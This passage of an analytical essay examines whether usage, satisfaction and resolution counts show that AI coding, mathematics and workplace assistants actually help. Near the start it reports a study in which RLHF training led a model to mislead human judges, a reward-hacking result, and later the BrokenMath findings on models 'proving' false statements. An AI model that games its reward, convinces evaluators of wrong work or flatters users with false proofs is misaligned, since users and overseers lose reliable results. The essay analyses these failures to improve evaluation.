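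Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the earlier paper's code and found serious problems in its other experiment, in which a model answered questions about a story. The software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer, and the program that assigned the rewards wasn't given the story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to be persuasive instead. When the critics supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges.

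The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, since real people don't have time to check everything either. That fairly describes many human judges, but it doesn't explain why the model should lack the story too.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming experiment, but they found that its software had cut short about a third of the puzzle descriptions and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. However, Wen and colleagues also trained a model using all of each puzzle's tests as the reward. Its programs became more correct, and people mistook incorrect programs for correct ones far less often than they did with the model trained on two tests. That run probably had the same length limits. If so, the limits can't explain the whole effect, and the narrow reward probably explains part of it. The programming result remains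 plausible, but nobody seems to have reproduced it.

The study also isn't a direct test of what Cursor does. The reward came from two tests, not from users, and the judges were students working with unfamiliar puzzles. A programmer working on her own project knows more about what the code should do and bears the consequences if it fails, but unlike the judges, she isn't paid to look for errors. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid judges, has led real products to mislead people. The GPT-4o update is the obvious example, although it concerned conversation, where users have much less to check.

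### Safeguards

Waiting longer before scoring an edit gives users more time to find problems with it. Heule and Katz already measure how much of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals, which could reveal a bug that takes a week to surface. But waiting conflicts with rapid training. In the 30 days Cursor might wait to score an edit, a five-hour training cycle could replace the model 144 times. Delayed results may therefore be more useful for auditing the training than for updating the model. They still don't reflect problems that nobody has found by the deadline, which include most security holes.

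A held-out check is a test that the developer doesn't use for training. Cursor runs CursorBench before each release. Naman Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the benchmark's tasks come from real sessions by the company's engineers. Many of the tasks use private code, so models are less likely to have seen the answers. Cursor also checks whether several measures move together, which would make it harder to mistake a quirk in one measure for progress.

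CursorBench isn't fully independent of user reactions, though. Its reference solutions come from code that engineers committed, so they may contain faults the engineers missed. Cursor also cites the benchmark's agreement with its measures of live use as a strength, but a benchmark that matches those measures may miss the same kinds of failure that users overlook. And a company that tests a new version every five hours will eventually release some that passed by luck. Cursor replaces the tasks every few months, which should limit this.

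Monitoring can catch changes that no single user would notice. Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when a tool's errors rise well above the usual rate for that tool and model. Similar alerts could cover how often the agent edits, asks questions or claims to have run tests. But somebody has to think of the right quantity to monitor, and an alert designed for sudden changes can miss slow ones. If each version edited 0.5% less often than the one before, no single step would look alarming, but after 100 versions, or about three weeks, the rate would be 39% lower. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

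These safeguards still don't measure d. Measuring it requires an independent check of work that users didn't complain about. In the example at the start of this section, 25% of the tasks that looked successful before training were failures. After training, the share would be 11% if the agent had improved and 33% if its failures had become harder to notice. Experts could usually tell which had happened by reviewing about 500 such tasks from before training and 500 from after.

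## Mathematics tools: answers, proofs and learning

Proof checkers such as Lean provide a stronger independent check for mathematics than test suites do for code, but most people who use an assistant for mathematics never run a proof checker. They ask for a number or for a proof in ordinary language, and mistakes in numbers are found in different ways from mistakes in proofs.

| What the user asks for | Who can check it | Cost of checking | What ordinary use reveals |
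|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical answer | Often the user | Seconds, if she can put the answer back into the problem | Errors that make something else go wrong |
| A written proof | Someone who knows the field | Minutes for an exercise, months or years for a major result | Very little, since a wrong proof can read like a right one |
| A machine-checked proof | Anyone with a computer can check the steps, but an expert must check the statement | Computing time, plus a careful reading of the statement | Invalid steps at once, but not a wrong statement |

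Suppose the shop owner wants to advertise a coat at 20% off and still receive $40 for it. The assistant adds 20% to $40 and tells her to price it at $48. If she checks by taking 20% off $48, she gets $38.40 and sees the mistake. If she doesn't check, she loses $1.60 on every coat and may never find out, because the coats still sell.

A written proof is harder to check because its conclusion can be true while its argument is wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relies on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on neither factor being negative. Both steps are wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 but the factorised one equals −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x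 + 1), does prove the claim. Since the conclusion is true, only someone who reuses the faulty factorisation will run into the error.

A specialist usually has to check AI work in research mathematics. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own current research, to test AI. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts eventually judged about five of OpenAI's ten solutions correct.

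AI reviewers can help, but they also miss errors. Liu reports that leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a number theory paper for twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, then found one. Liu presents OSVerify as one of his group's systems, so the comparison isn't neutral, but it shows that a paper can pass many AI reviews with a mistake still in it.

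### Proofs of false statements

A student may ask the assistant to prove a statement she wrongly believes, and a convincing but invalid proof will please her more than a correction.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how often models go along with this. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model alter each one to make it false but plausible. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the altered statements and discarded the poor ones, which left 504. One original problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon, and the altered version asked for a proof of the false claim that the difference was 40.

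The researchers gave these false statements to ten models from 2025 and counted how often each model "proved" one without noticing the flaw. They also tested the models on the original problems. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model and release date | False statements "proved" | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 29.0% | 58.2% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 43.4% | 46.8% |
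| o4-mini (April 2025) | 46.6% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) | 70.2% | 48.4% |

Models that solved more problems tended to "prove" fewer false statements (correlation −0.62), but DeepSeek-V3.1 solved slightly more of the original problems than Grok 4 and accepted far more false statements. A user who trusted DeepSeek-V3.1 because it solved her exercises would have had little warning that it might also accept a false statement.

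GPT-5 accepted false statements more often on problems that asked for a proof from the start. Its rate on those was 38.9%, which, together with its overall rate, implies about 12% on problems that originally asked for a number or formula. Difficulty probably explains part of the gap, since Petrov and colleagues say the problems with a final answer were generally easier. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. False proofs were therefore most common on problems the model couldn't solve, and a student may well be unable to solve them either.

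A language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 95% of the time. The exact rates are out of date because today's models are much stronger at mathematics. The study had no real users, so it didn't measure how many students would have spotted the false proofs.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a statement and its proof. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

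The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't know whether that statement is what the mathematician had in mind. Take the twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians have wanted to prove for well over a century. It says that however high you count, you can find a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime, as with 11 and 13. Here are a correct statement in Lean and one with a small mistake:

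```lean
-- Correct
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)

-- Mistaken
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ (Nat.Prime p → Nat.Prime (p + 2))
```

Both begin "for every n there is a p larger than n". The first then requires that p is prime *and* p + 2 is prime, while the second requires only that *if* p is prime, *then* p + 2 is prime. In logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first half is false, so any p larger than n that isn't prime satisfies the second statement. For n = 10 we can choose 24, and in general we can choose 2n + 4, which is never prime because it is even and greater than 2. The mistaken statement has a proof of a few lines, which Lean would correctly accept, but anyone who announced it as a proof of the twin prime conjecture would be wrong.

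The coverage problem arises here too, but only in the statement. An accidentally false statement has no proof, so people will eventually ask why nobody can find one. They get no such warning when a statement is accidentally too easy, because the proof succeeds.

Misstatements are common even when experts take great care. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand, without the proofs. The team reviewed every statement and then had AI models audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. One famous inequality, for example, fails in the smallest case because one side contains the logarithm of 1, which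 is zero.

The team fixed all of these before release, and nobody has reported another since. But the team started with the theorems that were easiest to state, so the error rate could be higher for the rest of the journal. Browning and colleagues also mention a larger collection, FormalConjectures, whose 3,604 statements have needed 511 fixes of this kind.

Finding formal proofs has become much faster. Within seven weeks of the dataset's release, people had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems, mostly with AI systems. People may now spend more time reading the statements carefully than checking the proofs. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool meant to make this reading easier by linking each assumption in the Lean theorem to the sentence in the paper that it comes from. Its developers also tried it on their own published work. In one paper, it proved 20 of 29 results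 and refuted two minor ones that the developers could not repair, so formalising a paper can expose errors that its authors missed.

A very long proof can have a short statement, which helped in the most famous case so far. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was written as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers.

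They could be confident about the statement because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis and the proved theorem matched it exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Mathlib has no such definition for most new theorems.

ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is extremely likely to be correct but that no human understands it yet. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't help people who hoped to learn why.

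### Claims that go beyond the proof

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper accompanying it is correct. When Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the faulty factorisation above and asked for a Lean version, it returned a correct proof that used the right factorisation. Lean accepted this proof, but a user would be wrong to conclude that her own argument was valid.

They found a similar mismatch in a much larger case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It released a written paper and a Lean proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments.

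Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. One of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

People can also misdescribe what a correct result achieves. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as "open", which meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed. Even if all the solutions had passed a proof checker, the manager's claim would have been false.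 GPT-5 did still help mathematicians by finding the papers.

A more recent dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the pure form of the theory exists. It described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit says this is exactly the weak kind of existence proof that the official description of the problem excludes. He quotes the description, which rules out such a proof unless it also establishes certain properties of the theory.

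Woit is a fierce critic of the company. Deciding whether he is right takes expert knowledge of both the proof and the problem, and can't be done by checking the Lean code. His later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that the physicists OpenAI asked to assess the work mainly confirmed that the code agreed with the written claims.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Some of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, which a computer can check, and others did not.

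About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers of these results mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, while someone has to check the whole argument for the rest. OpenAI warned that some unformalised results might contain errors, and described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

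OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. The company says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

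Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the share with errors, because nobody could have read most of the release by then. Liu reports that OSVerify later examined eleven of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one. The rates may differ so much partly because a careful search can find small mistakes as well as fatal ones. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that he also expected some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

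The share of formalised results also seems to vary by subject. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the researchers behind the *Annals* dataset, looked at thirty number theory manuscripts. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs, so the count may have risen.

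Readers may also give up before they reach an error. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A manuscript that nobody can follow will attract few corrections, so a lack of corrections is not evidence that it is right.

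An earlier and smaller release has held up better. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collected the expert assessments available by September and found no confirmed error that undermined a main result, though some checks were partial. Reviewers had also raised a false alarm about an error in one chapter, because a bar over a symbol had disappeared when somebody extracted the text from a PDF.

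Formalisation may not explain the better record, since OpenAI had picked ten results to showcase and experts gave them far more attention. Formal proof also didn't verify the claims made about the results. The press release said there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

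### Correct homework and worse exams

Students use mathematics tools for a different purpose, which is to learn to solve problems themselves. Their teacher already has the answers, and a correct answer on a student's worksheet is only indirect evidence that she can solve the next question like it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how far students' success with AI can differ from what they learn. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the mathematics course. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had the same model, GPT-4, with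 instructions designed to protect learning. A third group used neither. All of them then took an exam without AI.

The table uses the percentages in the paper's abstract, as quoted in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and sets the scores of the group without AI at 100.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

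Students with GPT Base did much better in practice than students who had never had AI, but 17% worse in the exam. GPT Tutor almost eliminated this harm, but students who used it did far better only in practice, and not clearly better in the exam. A company that compared the two versions by practice scores would have picked the better one, but it would also have concluded that both were far better than no AI, which the exam results contradict.

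The students who had used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. A satisfaction survey at the end of the sessions could therefore have favoured the tool that lowered exam scores.

The most likely explanation is that students let the assistant do the part of the work they would have learned from. In a hypothetical example, a worksheet has 20 exercises. One student does them all alone and gets 12 right. Another has the assistant solve 15, does the other five herself, and gets 18 right. Her mark is higher, but she has had only a quarter of the practice. Because she learned less, she will find the next worksheet harder and use the assistant more.

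The experiment covered one school, a few weeks' material and a model that is now very old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which would help students who study the solutions carefully, but would also make copying more tempting. But the finding agrees with the later trial of programming students in *(Im)Paired Programming*, in which students who had an agent built better programs but understood them less well.

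Losing some practice may not matter to an adult who needs one calculation and will always have the assistant. But somebody still has to recognise a wrong answer, and students who skip the practice may never learn how. An assistant could then keep more of its users partly because they had become less able to notice its mistakes. A teacher can check for this loss of skill with a short test that students take without the assistant. The test needs only a few minutes of class time and measures what students can do on their own, which worksheet marks don't show.

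## Enterprise assistants: resolved requests and required use

People who use an assistant at work often didn't choose it. Their employer bought it and may require them to use it whether or not it helps. Usage is evidence of success only when people are free to stop using an assistant that doesn't help, and these employees may not have that choice. Office work also includes many tasks that people can check only in part.

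| Task | What a quick check can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling accounts (matching a company's records to its bank statements) | Whether the totals agree | Two errors that cancel out |
| Querying a database | Whether the query runs and gives a plausible number | Whether it counted the right customers |
| Answering a customer | Whether the customer asks again | A customer who gave up or believed a wrong answer |
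| Summarising a meeting | Whether people who attended recognise it | A decision that the summary leaves out |
| Drafting a strategy | Whether the figures are right | Whether the strategy is any good, which may take years to learn |

The checks get weaker further down the table. Customer service is in the middle, and it deserves a closer look because companies already count successes there and some pay for their assistant per success.

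### When silence counts as success

Intercom, a software company, sells an assistant called Fin that answers a business's customers in chat. It charges $0.99 for each "outcome", which is usually a resolved request. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a customer can confirm a resolution by writing something like "OK thanks". But Intercom also assumes a resolution if the customer leaves after Fin's answer without asking for more help, and 24 hours without a reply counts as leaving. Intercom still used this definition in August 2026.

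The company says it bills when a frustrated customer simply leaves. It doesn't bill if Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. The rules don't mention a customer who phones the business or starts a new chat.

Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a stricter arrangement, in which a business pays only when the customer confirms that the answer worked. Stripe handles Intercom's billing, and its article is marketing that may describe an earlier version of the rules. A buyer who relied on it would think that every charge meant a customer was satisfied.

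Counting silence as success can make the worse of two assistants look better. Suppose the shop owner tries two assistants on her website, and 100 customers write to each (the numbers are invented):

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 50 | 60 |
| Unsolved, and the customer asks for a person | 20 | 30 |
| Unsolved, and the customer leaves | 30 | 10 |
| Counted as resolved | 80 | 70 |

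The second assistant solves more problems but has the lower resolution rate, because more of its dissatisfied customers ask for a person. The formula for apparent success gives the same figures if d is the share of failures that customers report in the chat (40% for the first assistant and 75% for the second). Here d can be low even if every customer notices the failure. Potts and Sudhof's "walkaway" conversations have the same ambiguity, but here such conversations are also billed.

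The shop owner could learn more by counting repeat contacts, which takes little more than matching names. If half of the customers who left unhelped phone or email her within a week, she would hear from 15 of the first assistant's 80 "resolved" customers and 5 of the second's 70. She still wouldn't hear from customers who gave up for good or believed a wrong answer.

A vendor that charges per resolution instead of per message earns nothing extra from a long, fruitless conversation, and has a reason to solve more problems. But it earns just as much if unhappy customers find it harder to ask for a person, and the resolution count can't distinguish this from solving more problems.

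### Faster answers from support agents

The best-known study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), also counts resolved requests, but a person handled every chat. It followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American firms for a large company that sells business software. An AI assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's documentation, and the agents could edit or ignore what it offered.

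The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, a now very old model. Only two people were available to train the agents, so members of the same team got access in different months. The researchers compared the change in each agent's results after getting access with the change among agents who didn't yet have it, adjusting for each agent's time in the job.

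| Measure | Average before AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | up 0.30 (15%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | up 0.37 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | down 3.7 minutes |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | up 1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction | 80 | down 0.12 points |

The satisfaction score comes from a survey sent to randomly selected customers. It is the percentage who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who wouldn't.

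Almost all of the gain came from speed. If agents handle 0.37 more chats per hour and resolve 82% of them as before, they resolve 0.30 more issues per hour, which matches the measured increase. This makes the result less sensitive to how the company counted resolutions. Some customers counted as resolved may have given up, but they would also have inflated the count before the company introduced the assistant. The gain would be misleading mainly if the assistant had made customers more likely to give up, and the steady satisfaction score is some evidence against that.

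The agents did not choose the assistant or their targets, and managers estimated that bonuses for measures such as chats per hour and resolution rate made up 20 to 40% of agents' pay. Even so, agents who followed the assistant's suggestions more closely gained more on average, so how closely they followed them was still informative. The best agents were an exception. They followed the suggestions more and more over time, even though the assistant slightly lowered the quality of their conversations while making them slightly faster. A company that tracked only the rate of use would have seen it rise among its most skilled agents and missed the drop in quality.

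*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth. This fits Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that less skilled agents gained most, resolving 30% more issues per hour. But weaker agents, like novice programmers, may also be less able to recognise a bad suggestion.

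### What civil servants reported and what observers saw

Support teams count the requests they finish, but most office workers have no similar measure, so trials of office assistants tend to ask people how much time they saved. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes the largest British trial, which gave 20,000 government employees a licence for Copilot, the assistant Microsoft builds into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*).

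One participating department, the Department for Business and Trade, went beyond these estimates in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), which covers 1,000 licences over three months in late 2024. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers. Of the 300 staff who filled in a diary of what they had used Copilot for, 72% were satisfied with the tool, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied, and most of the others left the question blank. More than two-thirds of licence holders returned no diary, and their opinions may have been less favourable.

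In Microsoft's own usage data, 64% of licence holders used Copilot in a typical week. The average licence holder took 72 actions with it in 63 working days, or slightly more than one a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, a person would need to save about 23 minutes with each action. That is possible for a long report but not for an email. The people who reported the 26 minutes may have used Copilot more than the average licence holder in this department.

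In the diaries, people recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The department then corrected the savings with unusual care, counting all the time spent on a task as a loss if the person hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images became a loss of 0.5 hours. The correction may be too harsh, since a new task can be worth doing, but the large drops show that much of the reported saving came from work that nobody used or would otherwise have done.

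The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summary of two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
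| Email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Copilot did well on the summary, which is fairly hard to check, and badly on the Excel analysis, which is easier to check. Yet in the diaries, staff were satisfied with at least 74% of the data analysis tasks they did with Copilot. They may have been satisfied with poor work, or their everyday analyses may have been easier than the assigned one. Each figure in the table comes from only two or three people, so a single weak Excel user could have produced the difference. The department says to treat these results with caution.

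The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, but productivity wasn't one of its key aims and it collected little data on the question. Six colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it. Some staff said they spent the saved time on more valuable work, while others attended training or took a walk at lunchtime, and a walk may benefit the employee without making the department more productive.

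The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) is more recent and has a stronger design, but it still depends on staff's own judgments. It covers 3,549 staff and surveyed a comparison group as well as Copilot users. Smith reports benefits in efficiency, job satisfaction and perceived quality of work in *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. The comparison group makes it easier to separate Copilot's effect from other changes at the department, but it doesn't correct for people misjudging their own speed, as programmers did in the 2025 trial. The Australian government acknowledges the same weakness in its own Copilot trial, which relied on participants' estimates of their own gains.

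### When employers require use

These civil servants could ignore Copilot, and about a third did in a typical week. Staff at some companies have less choice. The consulting firm Accenture has told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership will require "regular adoption" of AI, The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) reports. Accenture also collects data on some senior employees' weekly log-ins. The Decoder's *Accenture ties promotions to AI tool usage* adds that some employees call the tools "broken slop generators". An employee who thinks so but wants a promotion still has a reason to log in every week. *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) lists the accounting firm KPMG and the doorbell maker Ring among other companies that link AI use to careers or pay.

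A requirement like this can make usage figures almost useless for judging whether an assistant helps. Suppose an assistant helps 500 of a company's 1,000 employees, and that when use is voluntary, 80% of those it helps and 20% of the others log in each week. The assistant then has 500 weekly users and helps 400 of them (80%). Now suppose the company links promotion to log-ins, and the two rates rise to 95% and 90%. Weekly users increase to 925 although the assistant is no better, and only 51% of them benefit, about the same share as in the whole company.

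This example leaves out a possible benefit of the requirement. People who would otherwise never have tried the assistant may find that it helps them, and several British civil servants who began as sceptics used Copilot more as the pilot went on. But a company can't tell from compulsory log-ins whether this has happened. It would have to drop the requirement and see who keeps using the assistant.

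Counting tokens is worse than counting log-ins, because an employee can use any number of tokens without doing anything useful. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked colleagues by the tokens they used and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta's about 85,000 employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, roughly 400 times the company-wide average. At $5 per million, those tokens would cost $1.4 million.

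Amazon had a similar dashboard, Kirorank, for activity on its own coding platform. Amazon withdrew it after some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon had told staff that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that several employees thought managers were watching the counts anyway. According to Mediaweek, one employee told reporters about inflating the figures after being criticised in a performance review for using AI too little. Amazon replied that a group of employees had created Kirorank to raise awareness, and that the company never meant to promote AI use for its own sake.

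That employee's case suggests that some of the highest token counts may belong to the people the assistant helps least, because those who have found few real uses for it have the most reason to waste tokens. Roytburg connects the episode to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful when people make it a target. Something similar may have happened at the company that asked its engineers to double their pull requests, although colleagues can at least inspect the code in a pull request.

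These may be extreme cases. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, considers the reports about Meta and Uber overstated, and says the other organisations it looked at didn't have the poor incentives behind them. It also says most companies now set token budgets, which range from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. A budget makes usage more informative, because an employee who wastes tokens on a pointless task has fewer left for real work. How she uses them is then decent evidence of what she finds useful, though she may be wrong about what the assistant gets right.

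### Whether renewals are better evidence

A company that pays for an assistant can cancel, and it may judge the results more carefully than any single user does. It can compare teams, count finished work and hire someone to check a sample. Unlike a user, it isn't pleased by the assistant's flattery, and it may have a lot of money at stake. If the company measures what the assistant achieves and then renews the contract, the renewal is probably better evidence of success than even a very large number of log-ins.

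In her trial, the shop owner pays $79.20 for the first assistant's 80 counted resolutions and $69.30 for the second's 70, excluding any monthly fee. If she looks only at the resolution rate, she will renew the first. But if she finds out how many problems each one solved, she will renew the second, because it costs $1.16 per solved problem and the first costs $1.58.

Outsiders can therefore learn from a renewal only as much as the buyer measured. If a department renewed Copilot because 72% of its staff were satisfied, the renewal would reflect only their satisfaction. The Department for Business and Trade was separately assessing value for money. Companies also renew because changing suppliers is inconvenient, or because an assistant is included in software they already use. A vendor with 200 corporate customers on annual contracts gets only 200 renewal decisions a year, too few to detect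 a small difference in quality.

Buyers react to costs. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending on tokens. SemiAnalysis says that companies are switching employees to cheaper models and turning off premium versions. But a company can see its bill without knowing what it got for the money. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive", so there should be no limit. He may be right, but METR's survey of technical workers gives reason to doubt claims that large.

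The harder problem is that the buyer, the user and the person harmed by a mistake may be three different people. Suppose a retailer's finance director buys an assistant, and a clerk uses it to draft replies and sends one that wrongly says a customer can't return a $40 coat. The clerk closes the case quickly, and the director sees lower costs and one fewer refund. Only the customer loses anything, and he won't complain if he believes the reply. The director could measure costs, speed and refunds perfectly and still renew the contract partly because of the mistake.

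A renewal is stronger evidence that an assistant works when the buyer loses money from its errors. If the same assistant reconciles the retailer's accounts and misses a supplier's double billing, the retailer loses the money, and its auditors may well find out. The director could make the renewal better evidence by first withdrawing the assistant from a random half of the teams for a month. She would then compare how much work each half finished and have someone check a sample of it, including replies to customers who never wrote back.
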